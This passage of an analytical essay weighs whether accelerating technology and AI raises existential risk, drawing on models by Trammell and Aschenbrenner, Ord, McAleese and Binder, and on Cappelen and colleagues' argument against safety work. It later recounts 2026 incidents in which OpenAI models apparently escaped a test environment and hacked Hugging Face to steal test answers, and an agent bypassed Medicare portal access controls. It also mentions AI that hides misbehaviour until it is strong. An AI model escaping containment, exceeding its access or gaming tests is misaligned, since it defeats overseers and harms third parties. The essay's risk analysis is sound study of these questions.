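Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe these possibilities with an exponent, ζ. If technology advances s times as fast, the risk per year from new developments becomes s<sup>ζ</sup> times as large, but each stage takes 1/s as long, so the total risk from that stage becomes s<sup>ζ−1</sup> times as large. Speeding up therefore increases the total risk if ζ is above 1, reduces it if ζ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1.

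Both kinds of risk can be present. This table combines the ten experiments with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year from existing technology, assuming that the risk of each experiment rises in proportion to speed (ζ = 2).

| Pace | Years needed | Risk per experiment | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100 | 1% | 74.0% |
| 1.4 times as fast | 71 | 1.4% | 75.3% |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 2% | 73.9% |

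Some acceleration helps here, but doubling the pace brings no benefit. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes the December 2025 version on this point. If experiments become more dangerous when more of them happen at once, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The safest pace can be above zero and still be very slow. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates and gets a state risk of about 0.003% a year. With that figure in place of 0.2%, the safest pace in my example would spread the ten experiments over about 580 years and give a 97% chance of survival, compared with 90% at the original pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts from a hazard rate today of 0.1% a year, over thirty times Ord's state risk. It treats all of that hazard as state risk, and the case for speed depends heavily on that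 choice.

Some popular accounts of the paper miss this distinction. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* presents the paper as a reason to speed up AI, and argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger. That is correct if the danger comes from waiting between steps, but taking the steps faster doesn't reduce danger that comes from the steps themselves, and it increases that danger if engineers have less time to check their work. 2PM goes further and tells business leaders that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun," but this isn't true of risks that the development itself creates.

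Good policy may make faster technological development less dangerous. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against two simultaneous experiments as effectively as against one, so running them at the same time instead of one after the other halves how long the monitoring must be funded. Protective equipment doesn't offer this saving, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention both cases and conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

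### Who would buy the safety

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objected to the imaginary planner in remarks that a commenter quoted in the discussion of the early draft. He said that treating safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world assumes away nearly all of the problem. Such a planner would never have built nuclear arsenals, and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. Shulman argued that real governments bear only part of the harm from the risks they take, that politicians care more about their careers than about the world's survival, and that fear of conquest can push even a rich country into building dangerous weapons.

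The Cold War supports his view, because the United States and the Soviet Union both grew much richer in its first decades and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede part of this in the 2024 version. They say that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, in which Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve only with time, as they might if diplomats needed thirty years to negotiate a treaty however fast technology advanced. The hazard rate is A/(1 + t)<sup>2</sup>, where A is the level of technology and t is time. If A grows like (1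 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows like (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, that chance is zero.

They still maintain that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting. Shulman objects that it is both. The disagreement is therefore mostly about politics, and the history of nuclear weapons supports Shulman more.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticized an earlier version of the model on different grounds. According to Harris (2023), in *Summary*, Thorstad considered the Kuznets curve the best available argument for a time of perils but still found it unconvincing. In the model, danger came from consumption, so people could become safer by consuming less. Thorstad thought the most worrying risks came from technology itself. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows with the ability to make and distribute biological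 materials, even if consumption doesn't grow.

In the 2024 version, more advanced technology raises the hazard rate directly unless society gives up some consumption to offset it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this model withstands the criticism, and it does answer the complaint about where the danger comes from. But Thorstad also doubted that putting more people to work on safety would be enough, while the new model assumes that the hazard rate would fall if society kept consumption constant and spent all the gains from growth on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that without this assumption, only consumption falling to zero could prevent an eventual catastrophe. They defend the assumption as necessary for survival, but that doesn't show that it is true.

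### Ord's two curves

In his essay on progress, published by Forethought, Toby Ord asks whether moving everything forward makes the future better overall, rather than whether humanity survives, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. He draws a generally rising curve of quality of life over time, then redraws it one year to the left, as if science, the economy, culture and morals had all advanced by a year. The new curve is higher almost everywhere. Economists usually stop there, but Ord points out that the curve must end at some point.

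A small example shows why the ending matters. Suppose quality of life is 1 in the first decade, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10 in the tenth, after which humanity dies out. The total is 55. Now suppose people skip the first decade's level and start at 2.

If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because an asteroid hits the Earth, speeding up technology still leaves ten decades. Their levels run from 2 to 11 instead of 1 to 10, so the total rises from 55 to 65. People lose a decade at today's level and gain one at a level they would otherwise never have reached.

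If the technology available after level 10 kills everyone, speeding up progress also brings extinction forward. The decades then run from level 2 to level 10, and the total falls to 54 because nothing replaces the decade that people skipped. Ord compares the usual case for progress to a Ponzi scheme, since each year's improvement comes from the next and nobody asks what happens when the years run out.

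He doesn't say which ending is more likely. In the example, acceleration always loses one decade at level 1, and it gains a decade at level 11 if the date is fixed. On average, it is worthwhile if the chance that progress brings the end is below 10/11, or about 91%. If quality of life only doubled by the end, the threshold would be 50%. So acceleration can still be worthwhile when the ending is uncertain, but we can't assume that progress is always good.

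Ord's progress-driven ending is an extreme case of the transition risk that speed does not change. Faster progress brings the same disaster at the same level of technology, only sooner. Ord also considers whether progress could lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters, but he thinks this is hard to show because natural extinction risk is small and progress seems to have created larger risks.

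Clancy tries to quantify the choice for science as a whole, using forecasts from a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term predictions) debated future catastrophes. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median expert gave about 10%. In Clancy's model, the benefits of faster science outweigh deaths on that scale, but the risk of extinction can reverse that result. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. With the experts' figures, accelerating science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. That threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' figures, which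 Clancy leans toward.

### Superintelligence as protection

One version of the argument concerns superintelligence. If an aligned superintelligence could protect people from engineered pandemics and other new dangers, perhaps companies should build it before those dangers arrive, even if hurrying makes it less safe.

Ord published estimates of the main risks in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are one philosopher's judgments from before the current generation of AI, but people still use them because few others have estimated so many risks. McAleese groups them roughly as follows.

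| Source | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century | Kind of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Transition |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Transition |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Transition |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Transition |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | State |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | State |
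| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | State |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | State |

The state risks are far too small to justify hurrying. McAleese calculates that humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. The best argument for speed comes from the three transition risks other than AI, which add up to about 8.4% if they are independent.

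Suppose that superintelligent AI carries a 10% risk of human extinction no matter when people build it, and that an aligned superintelligence would remove every later danger. Humanity's chance of survival is then 90% if superintelligence comes first, but about 82% if other dangerous technologies come first, because humanity has to survive those as well. On these assumptions, building superintelligence first is safer.

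But the risk from AI probably depends on when people build it. If superintelligence came last, the chance of survival would exceed 90% if the extra time cut the AI risk from 10% to below about 1.7%. Such a large cut would be hard to achieve if AI is already fairly safe, but waiting is much easier to justify if AI is very dangerous now. In 2022 McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research would reduce this by one percentage point a year, so solving the problem would take about 50 years. If the other transition risks were spread evenly over the century, waiting those 50 years would add roughly 4% of risk but remove nearly all of the 50% risk from AI.

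These figures are uncertain. McAleese guesses that research will reduce the risk at a roughly steady rate, but he notes that if research had diminishing returns, the yearly danger from other technologies could eventually exceed the yearly gain from waiting. He also warns that during a long delay, computing power might become so cheap that many small groups could build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team.

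The claim that superintelligence would remove the other dangers needs support too. McAleese treats it as true by definition, since an aligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. Thorstad left AI out of his critique of the time of perils, saying the subject was too large for one paper. A commenter on Harris's post found this unsatisfactory, because AI is the main reason many people expect the perils to end. Another commenter calculated that if AI only halved a risk of 20% per century, permanently, humanity could expect 9 more centuries instead of 4, a large gain but far short of the vast future that longtermists hope for. The researcher Wei Dai replied that it was hard to think of a danger that would stay at 10% per century forever, since an advanced civilization could build defenses against every threat it knew about.

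Dai's reply is plausible for the distant future, but the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence protecting us from other risks soon after launch. If it only halved the other transition risks, building it first would give an 86% chance of survival instead of 90%. Waiting would then be safer if it cut the AI risk below about 6%, which is much easier than cutting it below 1.7%.

AI may also increase the danger it is supposed to guard against. Clancy points out that making biological weapons has always taken specialist skills, and that people who lack those skills could learn them from language models. Speeding up AI could therefore lead to engineered pandemics sooner, before any superintelligence exists to stop them.

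### Binder's rule for when to launch

Binder's forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* treats the choice as a question of timing. Each year of waiting adds some background risk of extinction, but lowers the risk of launching. Let m be the background risk per year and r the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. If a successful launch ends the background risk, the chance of surviving a launch after t years is

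e<sup>−mt</sup>(1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>),

where p₀ is the launch risk today. This is highest when the launch risk has fallen to

p* = m / (m + r).

Binder's example uses a background risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year. The threshold is then about 1%. The best delay would be about 29 years if launching today carried a 20% risk, and about 38 years if it carried a 50% risk.

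The formula closely resembles the one in Bostrom (2026), where the threshold at the same rate of research was 18.6% and the best delay, starting from a 20% risk, was eight months. The results differ because Bostrom counted the 2.5% of existing people who die each year in his model as a loss from waiting, while Binder's rule counts only the chance that everyone dies. Most of the deaths behind Bostrom's threshold come from old age and ordinary disease, so someone who argues for an early launch because of engineered pandemics can't use that threshold.

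A higher background risk makes an earlier launch reasonable. If that risk is 1% a year, the threshold rises to nearly 9%, and the delay from a 20% risk falls to about eight years. At 2% a year, which might describe a world where small groups could make extremely deadly viruses, the threshold is about 16%. But few published estimates come close to a rate this high. Ord's three transition risks average less than 0.1% a year, although they could be concentrated in a few bad decades.

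Slow research also raises the threshold. If the launch risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves little, and the rule recommends launching at a launch risk of about 9%, even with a background risk of 0.1%. The rule assumes that this rate of decline is known and constant. But nobody has measured how fast alignment research reduces the risk, so a company that wanted to launch could easily persuade itself that further research was achieving almost nothing.

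### Changing the order of technologies

McAleese's alternative to hurrying is to slow the other dangerous technologies. This is part of a broader approach that Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is to slow the technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. He called this differential technological development.

Favoring some technologies over others avoids most of the dispute about growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns speeding up all technologies together, but they accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than changing the pace of all research. Ord argues that if speeding up everything would be harmful but speeding up some things would be good, then speeding up only the rest must be worse than speeding up everything.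 This could mean favoring moral and institutional progress while delaying parts of science and the economy.

In a 1955 article that Clancy quotes, John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He wrote that governments had tried to keep military science secret and had succeeded for perhaps five years.

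Clancy replies that a five-year delay might be enough. If AI could soon produce good defenses against engineered viruses, keeping the viruses out of reach until then would be very valuable, but five years would achieve little if the defenses were fifty years away. Von Neumann's objection is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to develop slowly.

Slowing a technology worldwide also requires the cooperation that Shulman thinks governments lack. According to McAleese, a war between major powers, or merely a worsening of their relations, would make such cooperation harder. But hurrying superintelligence also requires cooperation if rival companies are to stop and check their systems before launching them.

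Some choices about which technologies come first can be made without a treaty. Clancy imagines a philanthropist who pays to make scientific institutions more effective. The grants speed up biology but not AI, because AI companies work mostly outside those institutions. As a result, terrorists learn to make new viruses before AI has produced a defense. The philanthropist could have avoided this by spending the money on something else.

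## Letting AI fail early, while the damage is small

The proposals so far disagree about how fast to develop AI, but they treat safety research as good. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that much of this research may do more harm than good, because it delays AI's first serious failure until the systems are powerful enough to make it far worse. They present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks wrong, and readers have to decide which premise to reject.

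### The doomed climber

An onlooker is certain that a rock climber will fall from a cliff. Four feet above the ground, the climber asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and take her higher, but not to the top. The onlooker should not give her the chalk, because she may break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls later.

The argument about AI has the same form.

1. AI will certainly have a serious failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
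2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome will be.
3. Safety work makes AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.
5. Therefore people should not do the safety work.

Premises 2 and 3 need to hold only on average. Suppose a failure in year 1 would kill 10,000 people, and the toll rises tenfold with each further year of progress. Without safety work, the first failure is equally likely to come in year 1 or year 2, so it kills 55,000 people on average. If safety work delays it to year 3 or year 4, again with equal chances, the average rises to 5.5 million.

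On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, one reader asked whether the argument was circular. The conclusion does depend heavily on the assumption that failure is certain, but it also depends heavily on how fast the harm grows. If safety work could prevent failure forever, its chance of doing so would have to exceed 99% for it to save lives on average in this example. If the toll only doubled each year, the chance would have to exceed 75%.

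The death toll also has a ceiling. Once AI can kill everyone, delaying its failure adds no deaths and gives people extra years, unless a later failure would bring something worse than death. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument applies only up to such a ceiling, if there is one. They also exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilizing a scalpel, which doesn't make the scalpel more dangerous later.

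### Optimism, Mitigation and Holism

The reply they call Optimism is that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Fewer accidents aren't enough, because AI can become more powerful during the longer gaps between them. They doubt safety can improve that quickly, and name three obstacles.

Bottlenecking means that every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people or equipment, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch. The Perfection Barrier is the difficulty of getting from very safe to almost perfectly safe. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, whereas a powerful system can do enormous damage without such precision. Equilibrium Fluctuation is a problem for people who hope to use AI to improve safety. Even if protection and danger grow at the same rate on average, danger will sometimes exceed protection,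 and the later that first happens, the worse the result.

These are good reasons to think the risk will never be zero, but they don't make failure certain. A risk of 1% in the first year that halved every year would add up to less than 2% over all time. The obstacles would have to stop the yearly risk from falling, and nobody has shown that they will.

Mitigation means limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it, just as it is harder to cancel the ripples in a pond than to avoid throwing the stone. They add that mitigation may change when failures happen. In the example above, a failure in year 2 kills 100,000 people. If mitigation made failure equally likely in years 1 and 3 instead, the average date would stay the same but the average toll would rise to 505,000. This seems a weak objection to measures such as stockpiling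 antiviral drugs, which have no obvious effect on when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation unless it encourages people to develop powerful AI faster.

Holism is the reply that people should count all the consequences of safety work, not only the size of the first failure. One version is that AI's benefits might outweigh even an eventual catastrophe, but the authors consider this a reckless gamble. Another version uses their example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the one on the town, which is fifteen times larger.

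The village example shows a flaw in the climbing analogy. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but a company whose AI fails keeps its researchers, chips and methods, and can continue from almost where it was. If its AI fails in year 1 and again in year 4, the two failures kill more people than the later one alone, so preventing the early one would have saved lives.

The authors answer that if they are right about one climb, they are right about every later climb. This answer works only if each climb starts from the bottom. Their better answer is that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. They must therefore also assume that people respond to a small disaster by stopping or becoming much more careful.

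### Stopping is also a safety measure

The onlooker could also tell the climber to come down. One commenter on LessWrong objected that the main safety measure people such as Yudkowsky propose is to pause or halt AI development, which the climbing example doesn't resemble. Premise 3 is false of a halt, since a halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful. The paper itself lists bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from its argument. If governments can achieve a halt, it is better than withholding safety work, because it avoids the small disaster as well as the large one. (Enforcing it might be dangerous, as the proposals for airstrikes showed.)

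Premise 3 is more plausible for research that also improves the product. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that training AI on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, was arguably crucial to its commercial success. But another LessWrong commenter observed that people seem to be rushing ahead even when they know of no promising way to align AI. If so, developers will build more capable AI even without safety research, and withholding that research only makes failure more likely at every level of capability.

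### Accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful systems (a technical plateau), or humanity might ban them (a cultural plateau). If people do build them, the systems might have no goals that lead them to destroy us (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight).

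A ban is hard to achieve because many people doubt the danger, companies and governments want the benefits, and each country expects its rivals to continue. Accidents might persuade the doubters and give governments an obvious capability to target with a ban. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a safety technology stops an AI in 2030 that could have destroyed a small city. Without the warning that the city's destruction would have given, nobody feels any need to intervene, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

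The authors estimate the danger by multiplying the chances that each of the four routes fails. In one example, someone gives a technical plateau a 5% chance, a ban 30% if that fails, alignment 20% if both fail, and oversight 10% if all three fail. The chance of destruction is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 48%. If an accident raised the chance of a ban to 50%, the chance of destruction would fall to about 34%.

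If destruction means the deaths of 8.2 billion people, an accident that killed a million people would save lives on average even if it raised the chance of a ban by only 0.02 percentage points. But if it lowered the chance by the same amount, the expected deaths would be about two million instead of one million. The calculation is useless without knowing whether an accident would make governments more or less likely to impose a ban.

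*AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. One of its precedents is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which injured nobody. The paper notes that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear plant from scratch since then. But American utilities had been canceling reactor orders before the accident, and two new reactors have since opened at an existing plant in Georgia. The paper's counterexamples include cars, which kill over a million people a year and keep getting bigger. None of the precedents has lasted close to the thousands of years that the paper says a ban would have to hold, and a ban that collapsed after twenty years might only postpone the risk.

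An accident could even speed up a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors who suffer equally from a disaster, whoever causes it. If their systems are equally risky, learning that a disaster would be worse gives neither of them a reason to let the other win. But each company might think its own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance. If a disaster would do a company 100 units of harm, winning the race cuts its expected harm from 10 units to 5. If an accident convinces the company that the harm would be 200 units, winning cuts its expected harm from 20 units to 10, so it has more reason to hurry. In the model, a severe accident could also slow the race by leading governments to impose liability or make the winner share its gains.

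Companies have sometimes reacted quickly when the public could see who was responsible. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company suspended testing within days. Deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) led to no comparable correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) attributes the difference to who controls the technology, since a few identifiable companies run self-driving cars while anonymous users make deepfakes. Its statistics are weak support, because none of the 17 events tested had a significant effect on reported self-driving car incidents. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that accidents will bring less correction as powerful AI spreads to more users.

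A useful warning may never come. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, and that companies could present smaller accidents as fixable glitches. Vredenburgh (2025), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, adds that some risks build up without visible failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so nothing prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile.

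### Expecting, hoping, declining to prevent and causing

Someone who merely expects an early accident can prepare for it, for example by drafting a ban in advance. *AI Survival Stories* calls this accident leveraging. Preparing in this way doesn't require believing that safety work is harmful, so it can be sensible even if the climbing argument fails.

Hoping for an early accident makes sense only if the alternative is a later and worse one. If the climbing argument were sound, it would support this hope, because failure would be certain. People who think that AI might never fail seriously should usually hope that it never does.

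The argument's actual conclusion is that people should decline to prevent the accident, at least by means that make AI more powerful. The line between this and leveraging is less clear than defenders suggest. *AI Survival Stories* says that people who favor leveraging may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after accidents to licensing AI beforehand, because liability is less likely to prevent accidents. In a reply to critics, its authors deny that they support allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. They apply that sense mainly to someone who is ordinarily expected to help and knows they could have prevented the harm. But people expect a safety regulator to prevent accidents.

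Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely in the hope that an accident will build support for a ban. She objects that this treats the victims merely as a means of protecting others. The strategy may also fail politically. Sterri and Skjelbred warn that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it as an argument for safety.

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather rely on anger about lost jobs. They suggest that supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects may help for now, because workers would suffer enough to demand a ban. This too would hasten a harm, though a less deadly one, to prevent a later harm. They acknowledge that it could bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in nineteenth-century England,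 failed to stop it, and that a ban in Europe might have no effect on the United States or China. Fast automation could also make AI harder to remove from the economy.

Causing an accident goes further than letting one happen. An early version of the climbing argument is based on the rule that people should do whatever has the highest expected value. By that rule, pulling the climber off the cliff at four feet might be better than withholding chalk. The final version avoids this result because premise 4 only forbids making things worse. Anyone who accepts the expected-value calculation but objects to pulling the climber off is relying on a separate duty not to cause harm. Sabotage would also make a poor warning, because if investigators discovered it, people would blame the saboteur instead of the AI and might distrust the next real alarm.

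### What followed the accidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were trying to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some experts had long thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act.

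AI had clearly caused the incident, but the damage was limited, and people disagreed about whether the incident was avoidable. One security researcher suspected a simple failure of controls in OpenAI's laboratory. Others disagreed about what the incident meant for policy on open models. Hugging Face had defended itself with a freely downloadable Chinese model because American commercial models refused to analyze the attack. Its chief executive wanted more open models without such restrictions, but Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, thought governments were more likely to restrict open models.

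Some American politicians responded quickly. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of incidents, and state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August about internal warning signs before the attack. But a bill requiring companies to report AI incidents was already before Congress, as CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) notes. The Trump administration had also begun to abandon its hands-off approach in the spring, after Anthropic, an AI company, showed that its Mythos model was very good at hacking. In June the administration restricted exports of Mythos and a related model because of a flaw in the related model's safeguards. It lifted the restrictions two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards.

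A case in Australia is better evidence that accidents lead to correction. In June an OpenAI agent got past the access controls of a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack, so one accident helped to reveal another. It did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a public mailbox.

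The Australian government set up a taskforce, and by November it was planning a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties". It intended to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. The breach may have changed policy less than these plans suggest, since the responsible assistant minister said it had confirmed the government's existing priorities. The government was not seeking a halt either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the United Nations that "we can't ignore AI or prevent it."

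These responses make AI companies more accountable but don't stop them from building more powerful systems. The climbing argument requires a much stronger response. However, a few months of reaction to accidents that killed nobody is poor evidence of what governments would do after one that killed 10,000 people.

Learning from an accident also requires access to the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) objects that OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation and that no American regulator could force it to hand over more. CNAS reports that OpenAI apparently learned of the attack only when Hugging Face described it publicly, and warns that companies can keep quiet about failures in their own systems.

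All these accidents happened while developers were trying to prevent them. By August the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had examined three involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents. Nobody needs to withhold safety work to get more warnings of this size. CNAS recommends requiring companies to report incidents involving their internal models, which would reveal hidden failures without causing more harm.

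## Making dangerous viruses to prepare for pandemics

People who prepare for a disaster can also cause one by accident. Some researchers think this happened in 1977, when H1N1, a type of influenza virus that had died out among humans twenty years earlier, began infecting people again. Chinese scientists isolated it in May, but the Soviet Union was the first country to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), and it became known as the Russian flu. Most of those who fell ill were 26 or younger, since older people had been exposed to similar viruses before and were still immune. The flu killed about 5 people in every 100,000, slightly fewer than seasonal influenza usually does, but the strain spread around the world and kept causing illness and death until 2009.

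### A virus that had been in storage

Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, so a strain that had circulated unnoticed since the 1950s should have looked different by 1977. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared a surface protein from the 1977 virus with those of older strains and found the closest matches in viruses collected between 1948 and 1951. They put the similarity at 98.4%, though the four differences they count among 566 amino acids would make it 99.3%. They conclude that the epidemic was probably not natural. *The re-emergence of H1N1 influenza virus in 1977* (2010) also reports that the virus was missing decades of evolution, and suggests that a laboratory accidentally released a frozen strain.

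Nobody has established how the virus got out. Rozo and Gronvall can't rule out a biological weapon but think it unlikely. They also doubt that a single laboratory accident was responsible, because almost identical viruses appeared in three parts of northeast China at nearly the same time. The WHO rejected a laboratory accident after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Their denials are weak evidence, since a laboratory that had released the virus would have had a strong reason to deny it.

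Rozo and Gronvall think vaccine work is the most likely source of the 1977 virus. Soviet scientists tested live influenza vaccines, made from weakened viruses, on almost 40,000 children between 1962 and 1973, and Chinese scientists ran similar trials. Many of the 1977 samples had a trait typical of viruses weakened for vaccines. C. M. Chu, a former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told the virologist Peter Palese that the virus came from vaccine trials in which researchers exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

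A scare in 1976 may explain why anyone was working with a virus that had died out. Early that year, an H1N1 virus from pigs infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the United States, but the virus never spread beyond the soldiers in training. Rozo and Gronvall think researchers may have used an old H1N1 strain to test the new vaccines. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, think it likely that laboratories thawed stored strains as part of the emergency response and that the virus then escaped by accident. They call fear of an H1N1 pandemic the "critical factor" behind the real one. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, treat an accidental release as established but call the connection with the American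 program only plausible.

The evidence that somebody had stored the virus is strong. The connection with the swine flu scare rests mostly on timing and on what Chu told Palese, and live vaccine trials had been going on for years before 1976. Still, the scare explains why scientists would have revived H1N1 in particular. If Burke and Schleunes are right, preparations for a pandemic that never came caused a different one.

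Rozo and Gronvall argue that if vaccine work caused the 1977 pandemic, the pandemic is much less relevant to research that makes viruses more dangerous. Furmanski (2015), in *The 1977 H1N1 Influenza Virus Reemergence Demonstrated Gain-of-Function Hazards*, replies that such research is supposed to lead to vaccines, so vaccine laboratories would receive the new viruses and could release them. He seems right. Rozo and Gronvall's better objection is that scientists in 1977 worked without modern safety rules and protective equipment, so we can't use the case to estimate how often a modern laboratory would release a virus.

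### Bird flu in ferrets

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. In the early 2000s, H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Researchers at two laboratories then created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to model transmission between humans. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* (2021), the researchers wanted to find genetic markers that health officials could look for in natural viruses.

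The later catastrophe here is a natural pandemic, and the nearer one is a pandemic that starts in the laboratory. Humanity would probably survive either, so the argument depends mainly on expected deaths.

### Two estimates of the risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the annual risk that one laboratory doing this research would start a pandemic. American laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment recorded 4 accidental infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

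Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a laboratory strain would kill between 1% and 60% of those it infected. With 7 billion people alive, that means 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths, or 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. (These are the figures from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Erratum* (2015). The original article had a lower death toll.)

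Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two ferret experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He calculated that his laboratory in Rotterdam, where ten people had access, would have fewer than one accidental infection every million years, and that an infection would spread to anyone else less than once every 33 billion years.

The two estimates of the chance of an outbreak differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier started from the same American records, then lowered the estimate in several steps. The table shows roughly how much each step contributes to the gap and how the critics answered in Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*.

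| Fouchier's assumption | Divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The records include no virus infections, and only ten people use the laboratory | 14 | The records are too short to show that the rate is low, and many people with access are rarely there |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs make infection less likely | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
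| Staff are vaccinated | 3 | The recorded infection rate already reflects vaccination in many cases |
| Staff take antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The recorded rate often reflects this too |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | The true figure is probably 5 to 8, if somebody notices the infection in time |
| Staff go into quarantine after an exposure | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and staff may not notice an exposure |
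| The virus has adapted to ferrets and not to humans | 2 | This makes the research less useful as well as less dangerous |

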